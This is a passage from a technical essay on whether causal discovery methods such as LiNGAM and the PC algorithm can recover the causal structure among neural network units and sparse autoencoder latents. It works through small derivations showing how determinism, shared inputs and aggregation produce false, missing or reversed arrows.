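which shares both S and U₁ with X₁. The formula above gives the dependence in each case.

| Nine inputs | d for X₁ → Y | d for Y → X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | −1.2/9 ≈ −0.13 |
| With a shared component | −1.2 × (32/81)/(80/81) = −0.48 | −1.2 × (72/6561)/(80/81) ≈ −0.01 |

A test that selects the direction with less dependence would therefore label the average as the cause of the input. The average is a good estimate of S, which does cause X₁. Max pooling keeps its boundary under any correlation, because a maximum is never below any of its inputs.

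Recording all the inputs does not rescue LiNGAM. With two independent inputs, Y = (X₁ + X₂)/2 leaves no residual, and X₁ = 2Y − X₂ is just as exact. After DirectLiNGAM removes the effect of X₁, the remaining variables are X₂ and X₂/2. Either one predicts the other perfectly, so their order is undetermined. A different model fits equally well:

Y = X₂/2 + E, X₁ = 2Y − X₂,

where E is independent of X₂ and has the distribution of X₁/2. Substituting gives X₁ = 2E, so the joint distribution is the same, although in this model changing Y would change X₁. The PC algorithm would still choose the true graph, because X₁ and X₂ are independent and the alternative achieves this only by cancellation. Correlation between the inputs removes that clue as well.

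When the analyst records every input to max pooling, the boundary and the ties remain, but the identifiability theorem no longer applies. The theorem requires each variable to have its own noise term, and a hidden pooled value has none. In the two-variable examples, the noise consisted of the unrecorded inputs.

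## What the nodes and arrows of a feature graph stand for

The architecture of a trained network fixes the direction of most arrows, so these directions can be known without recording any activations. A unit in layer 5 can affect a unit in layer 9 but not the reverse, because the network computes layer 5 first. In a language model that generates text from left to right, attention moves information only from earlier token positions to later ones, so position also fixes directions. Two features that the network computes in parallel, at the same layer and position, cannot cause each other, because directly changing one does not change the other.

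The same rule applies to the latents of a sparse autoencoder, but the TopK design used in many recent autoencoders adds a complication. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest coefficients at each position and sets the rest to 0, so raising one latent's score can push another out of the top k. Because either latent can displace the other in this way, the effect does not make one the cause of the other.

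The weights determine which of the arrows permitted by the architecture exist and how strong they are, so finding this out doesn't require a direction test. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, defines the number on each arrow as the derivative of a later latent's score with respect to an earlier latent's coefficient.

### Where the direction is still open

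The direction of an arrow can be unknown when one node covers several places in the computation. Suppose an analyst measures a concept as A = u₃ + u₇, the sum of readings at layers 3 and 7, and compares it with B = u₅, a reading at layer 5. If u₃ affects u₅ and u₅ affects u₇, then A causes B and B causes A. A test that assumes an acyclic graph cannot give a correct answer here. Splitting A into u₃ and u₇ makes the directions known again, because they follow the order of the layers.

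Recurrent networks raise the same difficulty. Their units at step t depend on the units at step t − 1, so two units can influence each other over time. If each unit has a separate node at each step, all arrows run forward in time, but averaging over steps turns them into a loop. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* describes a similar loop in climate data, which arises when instruments record more slowly than the variables interact. A language model is recurrent in this sense when it generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. The politeness of a whole reply and its level of detail could therefore affect each other. Arora and colleagues avoid such loops by treating the same unit at different token positions as different nodes.

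The remaining case is a concept that researchers define without locating it in the network, such as a model's estimate of how much its user knows. Its place in the order of computation is unknown until someone finds the units that represent it. Finding them usually takes interventions, which would also show the causal direction.

### A graph of the computation or a graph of the world

An arrow from "rain" to "wet street" in a feature graph could mean that changing the "rain" feature inside the network changes the "wet street" feature. It could also mean that rain wets streets in the world, and that the network's activations reflect this because the training text does.

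The two arrows can point in opposite directions, as a small derivation shows. Let R be the amount of rain on a street and S the water from street cleaning, independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let W = R + S be the street's wetness. A network reads W and S from its input and has to work out R. Its first layer holds b = W and c = S, and its second layer computes

a = ReLU(b − c) = R.

The ReLU changes nothing, because R is never negative. An analyst who records only a and b finds b = a + S, where S is uniform and independent of a. This is the LiNGAM model with a as the cause, so the test's result is that rain causes wetness. Inside the network, however, b causes a. Setting b to 0 makes a equal to 0, whereas setting a has no effect on b, which the network computed earlier. The test therefore recovers the causal direction in the world, which is the reverse of the direction inside the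 network.

The computational reading has considerable advantages. Mueller and colleagues point out that a network's own computation graph can serve as the full causal graph, from which researchers select or combine nodes. Researchers can record and set every variable in this graph and know every mechanism, which is true of almost no other system that scientists study. They can therefore use the weights or the result of an intervention as evidence for an arrow. Correlation is weak evidence because, as Mueller and colleagues note, units often correlate with a concept without affecting how the network uses it.

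Under the worldly reading, the analyst wants features that correlate with their concepts. This reading works best when the network's features accurately measure separate quantities, like a set of instruments. Those quantities may well have independent noise, which a direction test can use to orient an arrow. The analyst needs evidence that each feature tracks one quantity without much distortion, and that the quantities meet the test's assumptions. The result must then agree with experiments or settled facts about the world. Zeroing a feature in the network cannot confirm the result, as the rain example shows. Text is also a selected sample, because people write about what they find worth mentioning. If they mention streets mainly when the streets are wet, the sample is selected on the effect, which can reverse an inferred arrow.

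Interpretability papers seldom state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten such papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions. Eight relied fully or partly on a validation score, such as circuit faithfulness, instead. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the count is an illustration, not an estimate for the field.

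### Neurons as nodes

One advantage of neurons, however interpretable they are, is that every analyst of a given network gets the same ones. Arora and colleagues attribute their success with neurons to a privileged basis, which is a set of axes that the architecture singles out. A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately singles out the neuron axes. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Along axes rotated by 45°, the same vector has coordinates (x + y)/√2 = 0 and (x − y)/√2 = √2. ReLU leaves these unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1). ReLU therefore computes a different function along the rotated axes.

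The MLP outputs used in earlier comparisons have no such axes, and circuits built from their coordinates were about 100 times as large as circuits built from neurons. Mueller and colleagues note that there are infinitely many other candidate directions in activation space, and that finding them requires learning extra parameters that are not part of the network.

### What a larger dictionary adds

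A sparse autoencoder learns such parameters, and its user chooses how many latents it has. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tests whether this choice matters. The paper defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

Their method, stitching, moves latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small and compared latents by the cosine similarity of their dictionary vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7. Adding novel latents to the smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstructions, because they carried information the smaller autoencoder had missed. Adding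 the others usually made reconstructions worse, because they duplicated information it already had.

Lin and Liu, among others, summarise the result by saying that about a third of the larger dictionary's features are absent from the smaller one. The figure probably goes back to an earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, which gives 35%. For the pair that both texts describe in most detail, with 768 and 1,536 latents, the share is 43% (657 of 1,536). One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.35. Together, the 657 latents cut the smaller autoencoder's squared error by almost 10%. The share depends on the similarity threshold, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.7 for a different language model.

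A latent missing from the smaller dictionary is an unrecorded variable in the causal analysis. If it stands for something that drives two recorded latents in a later layer, causal sufficiency fails, and the analyst sees no sign of the failure in that dictionary.

A larger dictionary fills gaps but also merges concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of inputs with one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square". Each input then needs only one active latent instead of two, which training rewards. To look for such merging in practice, they trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary vectors of the first. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany.

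Merging changes which latents are independent. Suppose all nine combinations of colour and shape are equally likely. With six latents, "blue" and "square" are independent, because each is active on 1/3 of inputs and both are active on 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. With nine latents, "blue square" and "red circle" are each active on 1/9 of inputs. If they were independent, they would both be active on 1/81 of inputs, but they are never active together. The same is true of every other pair of the nine latents, so every pair is dependent, even though the inputs and the network are the same.

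### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Two autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features if their training starts from different random values, or seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. But Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 autoencoders of equal size. The type of autoencoder probably explains part of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders less stable than ReLU ones.

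Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in the others, using the same 0.7 threshold. The average was about 75%. The table compares three types with similar numbers of active latents. "Stable" latents reappear in at least 95% of runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%.

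| Type | Active latents per input | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

With longer training, the share of unstable latents levelled off at around 8%. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents from different runs span roughly the same lower-dimensional part of activation space, so they aren't random, but each run divides that part up differently.

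Such a region may have no fixed causal graph. If its activity consists of two independent uniform variables X and E, a dictionary with one latent for each shows no dependence, but a dictionary rotated by 45° measures X + E and X − E, which are dependent, as the LiNGAM example showed. The seed would then determine whether the latents have any dependence to analyze with a direction test.

Li measured the effect on whole graphs between two layers of a small language model. The score is the share of one seed's graph, by squared weight, that can be rebuilt from another seed's graph. It was 0.22 when latents were matched one to one, and 0.57 when each latent was written as a combination of a few of the other seed's latents. For the part of the graph on active latents, such combinations scored 0.85 when they could include the other seed's inactive latents and 0.47 when they could not. Most of that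 drop came from excluding latents just below the top-k cutoff. The two graphs therefore share much of their computation, but individual nodes and arrows don't show it reliably.

*Aligned Training* (2026) presents a training method that makes dictionaries more similar across seeds for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders. Other reports of stability should be interpreted cautiously. According to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), one type of autoencoder known for its stability was stable because all runs began with the same dictionary, so the comparison did not test whether runs that start with different dictionaries converge.

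Stability helps detect meaningless features. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although automatically written descriptions of the latents could still score well. But a perfectly stable dictionary can still be the wrong one for causal purposes if every run converges on variables that are no longer causally related.

### How an edge can vanish

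Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, give a simple example of this. Let the true variables follow an additive-noise model,

s₁ = n₁, s₂ = h(s₁) + n₂,

with n₁ and n₂ independent. The true graph is s₁ → s₂. An encoder that sees both variables can learn

z₁ = s₁, z₂ = s₂ − h(s₁) = n₂.

The encoder has replaced the effect s₂ with the effect's own noise term n₂. The learned variables z₁ and z₂ are independent, so the correct graph over them has no arrow. No information is lost, because s₂ = z₂ + h(z₁). If h(s) = s², then s₁ = −2 and n₂ = 0.5 give s₂ = 4.5. The encoder outputs (−2, 0.5), and a decoder recovers 0.5 + 4 = 4.5. Squaring is non-invertible, but that makes no difference here, just as it makes no difference to the residual in a direction test.

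An encoder can even reverse the arrow. With h(s) = s and non-Gaussian noise, LiNGAM would identify s₁ → s₂ from the true variables. The table includes the two encodings above and a third, the average and the difference.

| Learned variables | In terms of the noise | Arrow that LiNGAM finds |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ and s₂ | n₁ and n₁ + n₂ | From s₁ to s₂ |
| s₁ and s₂ − s₁ | n₁ and n₂ | None |
| (s₁ + s₂)/2 and s₂ − s₁ | n₁ + n₂/2 and n₂ | From the difference to the average |

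All three encodings are invertible and contain the same information. LiNGAM gives a correct answer each time, about different variables.

Ong and colleagues also prove that if each learned variable is a smooth, invertible function of a single true variable, then requiring an additive-noise model forces that function to be a straight line for every variable that has a cause. This rules out nonlinear distortion of those variables, but not the mixing of several true variables into one learned variable. The proof assumes that the learner already has the right graph.

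They argue that training tends to avoid the bad solution in practice, but their evidence is thin. On simulated images of a pendulum and its shadow, their method's graphs contained 4.0 errors on average, counting arrows to be added, removed or reversed. The true graph has four arrows, because the pendulum's angle and the light's position each affect the shadow's length and position. A graph with no arrows would therefore have four errors too. They also used the true variables to choose the training settings.

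Sparse autoencoders are not trained to make latents independent, but sparsity can lead to the same place, as a further derivation shows. Let s₂ = s₁ + n₂, where s₁ and n₂ are never negative and each is nonzero on 10% of inputs, independently. Let the network store s₁ along v₁ and s₂ along v₂, two perpendicular vectors of length 1. The activation vector is

x = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ = s₁(v₁ + v₂) + n₂v₂.

A dictionary with v₁ and v₂ has latents s₁ and s₂, which are active on 10% and 1 − 0.9² = 19% of inputs, for an average of 0.29 active latents per input. A dictionary with v₁ + v₂ and v₂ reconstructs x just as well, but its latents are proportional to s₁ and n₂, and an average of only 0.20 are active per input. It also has a smaller penalty on the size of the coefficients. If s₁ and n₂ both have mean μ, the coefficients add up to an average of μ + 2μ = 3μ in the first dictionary and √2μ + μ ≈ 2.41μ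 in the second, once v₁ + v₂ is rescaled to length 1. For any seed, training for sparsity would therefore favour the second dictionary, which has no arrow between its latents.

### What causal abstraction requires

Researchers often treat a group of units as one node. For example, Arora and colleagues identify small sets of neurons that together perform one step of reasoning, such as going from a city to its state. The theory of causal abstraction sets out when such a higher-level graph is legitimate. If we intervene on the units, run the network, and then summarise the result in terms of the higher-level nodes, we should get the same answer as if we had summarised first and then made the corresponding intervention in the higher-level graph.

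*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* describes a standard example of a variable whose effect has no single value. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which affect heart disease differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that risk = 2·LDL − HDL. Raising the total by 1 through LDL raises the risk by 2, but raising it by 1 through HDL lowers the risk by 1. An arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease therefore does not determine what an intervention on the total would do.

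The same check works for a network. If a later unit receives w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, the sum a₁ + a₂ is a sound node for that unit only when w₁ = w₂. Average pooling meets this condition if later layers receive nothing from the window except its average. Sums of latents will rarely meet it, because each latent has its own outgoing weights.

Analysts without interventional data sometimes settle for a weaker conclusion. The paper on vector-valued variables argues that an aggregate such as total cholesterol can still help show whether cholesterol, treated as the pair of LDL and HDL, causes heart disease, provided the result is not read as a claim about the total. This works only if the aggregate preserves the relevant independences, which it may not.

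Aggregation can hide a dependence. If Y₁ = X + N₁ and Y₂ = −X + N₂, then X drives both components, but their sum is N₁ + N₂, which is independent of X. In the paper's less contrived example, the analyst keeps only the first principal component of each group, which is the weighted sum that varies most. If one group affects another through a component with less variance, the arrow between them disappears.

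It can also create one. Let X affect Z only through the pair Y₁ = X + N₁ and Y₂ = N₂, with Z = Y₁ + N₃ and every independent term having variance 1. Given both components of Y, X and Z are independent. Now replace the pair by its sum A = X + N₁ + N₂, which has variance 3. The covariance of X and Z that remains once A is known is

Cov(X, Z) − Cov(X, A)·Cov(Z, A)/Var A = 1 − (1 × 2)/3 = 1/3.

The PC algorithm would keep a link between X and Z that does not exist in the original graph.

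The paper's preferred remedy is to use whole vectors as nodes and test independence between them, although such tests become unreliable when the vectors have many dimensions. This approach allows deterministic relations inside a vector, but it still requires causal faithfulness between vectors and independent noise for each one, and successive layers of a network meet neither requirement.

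## Hidden units share inputs and have no noise of their own

After training, a network's internal values contain no randomness of their own. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small feedforward network as

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂),

where the input X is the only random quantity. Once the input is fixed, so is every activation. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to 0, would add randomness at each unit, but engineers normally use it only during training. A language model that samples its output uses random numbers only to choose the next token. That token then becomes part of the input, and every activation is an exact function of the tokens so far.

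Hidden units share inputs and have no noise of their own, which breaks LiNGAM's assumptions. *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) includes among these assumptions that every variable has a noise term with non-zero variance. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) adds that assuming these terms are independent amounts to assuming causal sufficiency, because a hidden common cause would make two of them dependent.

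What plays the part of noise in a network is the contribution of other units. Let a later unit compute

z = u₁a₁ + (u₂a₂ + … + uₘaₘ).

A test of whether a₁ causes z has to treat the bracketed expression as noise, which must be independent of a₁. But a₁, …, aₘ are all computed from the same layer below. If they are weighted sums of independent non-Gaussian inputs, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem implies that two of them can be independent only if they share no inputs. In a fully connected layer, they generally share all their inputs.

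One might hope that this dependence becomes negligible in a wide network, but a short derivation suggests otherwise. Take n uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and give each unit a random weight vector of length 1. The correlation ρⱼ between a₁ and aⱼ is the dot product of their weight vectors, which has mean 0 and variance 1/n. The slope of a regression of z on a₁ is then

u₁ + u₂ρ₂ + … + uₘρₘ,

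of which only u₁ is the effect of a₁. If the outgoing weights are independent with mean 0 and variance s², the remaining terms together have variance (m − 1)s²/n. When the layer has about as many units as inputs, the error is typically as large as the weight itself. With four times as many units, it is twice as large.

### A network with three hidden units

A network small enough to work out by hand shows what happens to the graph. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let

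h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z = ReLU(h₂ − h₁).

These sums are never negative, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, giving h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₁ + x₂ and z = x₂. An analyst records h₁, h₂ and z but not the inputs. The true graph over the hidden values has two arrows, h₁ → z and h₂ → z. No arrow joins h₁ and h₂, which the network computes in parallel.

DirectLiNGAM begins by regressing the other variables on each candidate. Up to constants, the residuals are:

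- with h₁ as the predictor, x₂ for both h₂ and z, which is independent of h₁;
- with z as the predictor, x₁ for both h₁ and h₂, which is independent of z;
- with h₂ as the predictor, (x₁ − x₂)/2 for h₁ and (x₂ − x₁)/2 for z, both of which depend on h₂.

So h₂ cannot come first, while h₁ and z tie. Whichever goes first, the other two variables have identical residuals and also tie. That leaves four causal orders, all of which fit the data exactly.

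| Causal order | Fitted equations | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| h₁, z, h₂ or z, h₁, h₂ | h₂ = h₁ + z | h₁ → h₂, z → h₂ |
| h₁, h₂, z | h₂ = h₁ + noise, z = h₂ − h₁ | h₁ → h₂, h₁ → z, h₂ → z |
| z, h₂, h₁ | h₂ = z + noise, h₁ = h₂ − z | z → h₂, z → h₁, h₂ → h₁ |

LiNGAM's identifiability theorem doesn't determine which of the three graphs is correct, because it requires three noise terms and the data contain only two. Analysts usually prefer the graph with the fewest arrows, which here is the one where h₂ = h₁ + z. The other two graphs also need effects that cancel exactly, which most analysts would consider implausible. But the selected graph adds a false arrow h₁ → h₂, omits h₁ → z and reverses h₂ → z.

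The PC algorithm, which does not assume linearity, returns the same wrong graph. Because h₁ and z are independent but become dependent given h₂, the algorithm makes h₂ a collider.

Interventions expose all three errors. For the input x₁ = 0.3, x₂ = 0.5, the network computes h₁ = 0.3, h₂ = 0.8 and z = 0.5. If an experimenter sets h₁ to 0, h₂ stays at 0.8 and z rises to 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The fitted model predicts that h₂ will fall to 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and that z will stay at 0.5. The table gives the means over all inputs. Without an intervention, the means of h₁, h₂ and z are 0.5, 1 and 0.5.

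| Intervention | Means in the network | Means that the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Set h₁ to 0 | h₂ = 1, z = 1 | h₂ = 0.5, z = 0.5 |
| Set h₂ to 0 | h₁ = 0.5, z = 0 | h₁ = 0.5, z = 0.5 |
| Set z to 0 | h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 1 | h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0.5 |

### A cause for each error

The false arrow appears because causal sufficiency fails. The unrecorded input x₁ feeds both h₁ and h₂, which gives them a covariance of 1/12. A model without hidden causes can account for that covariance only by including an arrow between h₁ and h₂.

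The missed arrow comes from cancellation. x₁ reaches z through h₂ with weight 1 and through h₁ with weight −1, so z is independent of x₁ and therefore of h₁. Changing the second weight to −0.9 gives z = 0.1x₁ + x₂, which makes z and h₁ dependent again. Random weights would almost never cancel exactly, but training produces at least approximate cancellation when a unit learns to isolate one part of a mixture, because the unit has to subtract the other parts.

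The arrow is reversed because z has no noise of its own. Even with the weight at −0.9, removing h₁ leaves x₂ as the residual of both h₂ and z, and identical residuals contain no information about which variable came first. If z had independent non-Gaussian noise, the residuals would differ, and LiNGAM could orient the arrow.

Recording the inputs would restore causal sufficiency but make the determinism worse. The columns for x₁ and h₁ would be identical, as would those for x₂ and z, so nothing in the recorded values would show that x₂ is an input and z an output.

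### Independences that no graph explains

Determinism causes a more general problem for tests of conditional independence. In a chain X → Y → Z with Y = f(X), Y and Z are independent given X even though Y causes Z. This violates causal faithfulness, and *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) notes that deterministic variables frequently cause such violations.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, describe another way determinism creates extra independences. Suppose X causes and fully determines Y, and Y has two effects, Z and W. The graph implies that Z and W are independent given Y. Because X determines Y, they are also independent given X, which the graph does not imply. Any two later units that take input from the same unit can produce this pattern.

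In general, no graph matches such data. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a list of numbers X, their mean Y, and a variable Z equal to Y plus independent noise. This is average pooling with noise added afterwards. X and Z are independent given Y, and Y and Z are independent given X. Any DAG that implied both independences would also imply that Z is independent of X and Y together, which is false.

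In a whole network, too many graphs satisfy the Markov condition. The inputs determine every unit's value, so the condition holds even for a graph whose only arrows run directly from the inputs to each unit. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) uses this fact to simplify its causal model by substituting each layer into the next until every output neuron is a function of the input layer alone. A fifty-layer network can therefore produce exactly the same data as a set of separate functions that each compute one unit directly from the inputs.

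As a remedy, Li and colleagues search for the graph with the fewest arrows that still satisfies the Markov condition. An exhaustive search is slow, so they first find the deterministic variables (those that other variables determine), run a faster search over everything, and then search exhaustively only around the deterministic variables. With unlimited data, exhaustive search finds the correct equivalence class if that class is the unique sparsest one. The three-unit network doesn't meet this condition. When the inputs are recorded, the true graph has five arrows, but a graph with four also satisfies the Markov condition: x₁ → h₁, x₁ → h₂, x₂ → h₂ and x₂ → z. This sparser graph has no arrow between hidden units. When the inputs aren't recorded, the search returns the same wrong graph as PC.

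Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a factored space model, which starts from independent background factors and assigns each variable a history, the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories do not overlap. One variable comes before another in "structural time" if its history is contained in the other's. These definitions apply to both random and deterministic relationships. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of distributions for the factors.

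Their theory covers only finite spaces, but a version of the three-unit network fits if x₁ and x₂ take the values 0, 0.1, …, 1. The history of h₁ is {x₁}, that of z is {x₂}, and that of h₂ is {x₁, x₂}. The model correctly makes h₁ and z independent. However, it places z before h₂, although the network computes z from h₂. Structural time is based on the factors that determine each value, and z depends only on x₂. Histories do not record the order in which the network computes its values.

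### Linear models with shared or dependent noise

Linear methods can handle some deterministic relations. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) uses a model in which variables may share noise sources and need not have their own. The algorithm uses ICA or a similar method to find which sources each variable contains. It then treats one variable as a possible cause of another if the first has a strictly smaller set of sources.

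An example shows how this can work:

a₁ = s₁ + s₂, a₂ = s₂ + s₃, a₃ = a₁ + a₂ = s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃.

Both a₁ and a₂ are possible causes of a₃. The source s₁ reaches a₃ only through a₁ and has coefficient 1 in both a₁ and a₃, so the effect of a₁ on a₃ is 1. By the same argument with s₃, the effect of a₂ on a₃ is 1. Subtracting a₁ and a₂ from a₃ leaves zero, so a₃ is exactly a₁ + a₂. The algorithm recovers a deterministic unit even though its two causes share a hidden source.

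Yang and colleagues require an effect to contain every source of its causes, but h₁ contains x₁ and the subtraction that produces z removes it. They also require an effect to contain at least one source that each direct cause lacks, but every source in z is also in h₂. On the three-unit network, their algorithm finds that the sources of h₁ and z are both subsets of those of h₂, so it again returns h₂ = h₁ + z. In a fully connected layer, every unit usually contains every source, so no unit's set of sources is strictly smaller than another's and the algorithm finds no possible causes.

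In their simulations, with 5 to 10 variables, the algorithm was more accurate than four LiNGAM methods on data from their model. Those four methods tended to turn shared sources into extra arrows, as happened between h₁ and h₂. The researchers also note that the direction between just two variables cannot be recovered when one is an exact linear function of the other.

Two methods from 2026 keep a noise term for every variable but relax the requirement of independence. Mesters, Ribot and colleagues (2026), in *Causal discovery under mean independence and linearity*, begin by showing how LiNGAM fails when noise terms share a scale. Let X₁ = ε₁ and X₂ = X₁ + ε₂, where ε₁ = σZ₁ and ε₂ = σZ₂. Z₁ and Z₂ are independent uniform variables with variance 1, and σ² is 0.1 or 1.9 with equal probability. The two noise terms are uncorrelated, but both tend to be large at the same time. With |Cov(A², B²)|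 as the measure of dependence, the residual scores 0.81 in the true direction and

¼·|0.258 + 0.258 − 2 × 0.81| ≈ 0.28

in the reverse, where 0.258 is the excess fourth moment of each noise term. A method that prefers the smaller value reverses the arrow even with unlimited data.

Neural networks easily produce a shared scale. For positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so in a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying every input by c multiplies every activation by c. If some images have more contrast than others, many units' activations will be large or small together.

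Mesters and colleagues therefore assume only that an earlier noise term does not predict the mean of a later one, though it may predict its spread. Their algorithm, DirectLiMIAM, follows the steps of DirectLiNGAM but checks only whether the mean of each residual changes with the predictor. In simulations with two to six variables, it clearly outperformed DirectLiNGAM when the noise terms were dependent and did about as well when they were independent.

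This relaxation does not help with the three-unit network. Mesters and colleagues still assume that noise terms are uncorrelated and have non-zero variance. The weaker check also discards useful evidence. By symmetry, the mean of x₁ given x₁ + x₂ is half the sum, so both residuals from a regression on h₂ have mean 0 for every value of h₂. The check therefore cannot determine which of the three variables comes first in the causal order, whereas DirectLiNGAM could at least rule out h₂. Mesters and colleagues' theorem excludes such coincidences as exceptional.

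*Bayesian ICA for Causal Discovery* (2026) instead scores complete causal orders. An order scores 0 if the noise terms it implies are mutually independent, and above 0 otherwise, so the method can rank orders when hidden causes prevent exact independence. But each of the four orders in the table above implies the noise terms x₁, x₂ and a constant. A constant is independent of everything, so all four score 0.

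### Inferring direction from an exact function

Information-geometric causal inference was designed for relations without noise. In *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2010) assume that Y = f(X), where f is invertible and independent of the distribution of X. Where f is nearly flat, many values of X map to nearby values of Y, so the density of Y is high and the inverse function is steep. An analyst who takes Y as the cause would therefore find that its density is related to the slope of the inverse function, contrary to the independence assumption.

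The simplest version rescales both variables to run from 0 to 1 and computes

C = average of ln |f′(X)| over the data.

A negative C indicates that X causes Y, and a positive C indicates the reverse. If X is uniform and Y = X², the slope is 2X and C = ln 2 − 1 ≈ −0.31, so the method correctly infers that X causes Y. For a straight line, C is 0 and the method can't determine the direction.

If the function is still Y = X² but X has density 2x, then C = ln 2 − 1/2 ≈ +0.19, and the method wrongly infers that Y causes X. Y is uniform here because the function stretches the range where X is most common. Functions that spread their inputs evenly in this way violate the independence assumption. The assumption is doubtful for any trained network, since training fits each layer's weights to the activations that layer receives.

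The method also requires invertibility. For X uniform between −1 and 1 and Y = ReLU(X), the slope is 0 over half the range, where its logarithm is undefined. One of Daniušis and colleagues' two estimators skips pairs of neighbouring points with equal values. After rescaling, the active half has slope 2, so C = ½·ln 2 ≈ +0.35, and the estimated direction is from Y to X. The other estimator compares entropies by summing the logarithms of gaps between neighbouring values, so its result depends on how the software treats tied zeros.

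Daniušis and colleagues leave out non-invertible functions because they regard that case as solvable: Y is a function of X, while X is not a function of Y. In a network, this reasoning can give the wrong direction. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and let

u = ReLU(x), v = ReLU(−x), w = u − v,

where w is the pre-activation of a later unit. Since u − v = x, w equals x. An analyst who records only u and w finds that u = ReLU(w) exactly, whereas u = 0 leaves w undetermined. The obvious conclusion is that w causes u through a ReLU. In fact u causes w: setting u to 0 removes the positive values of w, and setting w has no effect on u. The unrecorded unit v shares its input with u and supplies what u lost.

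Few pairs of units would meet the method's assumptions even without these difficulties. In *Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference*, Janzing, Steudel and colleagues (2014) assume that the two variables have no common cause. They concentrate on the noiseless case, where one variable is a function of the other, because the theory for noisy relations was only preliminary. In the three-unit network, no hidden value is a function of just one other.

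### Adding noise to every unit

If a network has no noise, an experimenter can supply some. For each input, the experimenter adds a fresh random number to each unit's activation and passes the result on:

aᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ) + Nᵢ,

with all the Nᵢ independent. Every unit now has its own noise term, and it enters after the ReLU. If the noise went into the pre-activation instead, the ReLU would follow it, and an additive-noise test would work only on recorded pre-activations.

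In the three-unit network, the equations become

h₁ = x₁ + N₁, h₂ = x₁ + x₂ + N₂, z = ReLU(h₂ − h₁) + N₃.

If the analyst also records x₁ and x₂, no unit is an exact function of the others and no hidden common cause remains. If the noise is also non-Gaussian and small enough that h₂ − h₁ is almost never negative, the relations are very nearly linear and LiNGAM can recover all five arrows. x₁ and z are still independent because x₁'s effects on z cancel. This can still mislead PC, but not LiNGAM, which does not assume causal faithfulness.

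If the inputs are left out, only some of the recovered arrows are correct. Predicting z from h₁ and h₂ leaves the residual N₃, which is independent of both, so the two arrows into z are correct. But x₁ affects both h₁ and h₂, so regressing either on the other leaves a residual that depends on the predictor. A method that must choose a direction will still add a false arrow between them. To avoid this in a deeper network, the analyst has to record everything through which earlier layers can affect the units under study.

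The amount of noise also matters. Let Y = X + N, where X and N are independent and uniform and N has q times the variance of X. The reverse residual is

R = X − Y/(1 + q) = (qX − N)/(1 + q).

Applying the measure d = Cov(R², Y²)/(Var R · Var Y), as for average pooling, gives

d = −2.4q/(1 + q)².

When the noise and the signal have equal variances, d is −0.60. When the noise has 1% of the signal's variance, d is about −0.024, and detecting it takes roughly 650 times as many observations. More noise makes the test easier but changes the network more.

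Adding a noise term Nᵢ to every unit is itself an intervention, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* defines as a change to one or more structural equations. The resulting graph therefore describes the noisy network rather than the original. Units in the noisy network may receive values that never occurred in training, such as negative activations. A language model may also partly compensate for the noise, as in the self-repair that *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes.

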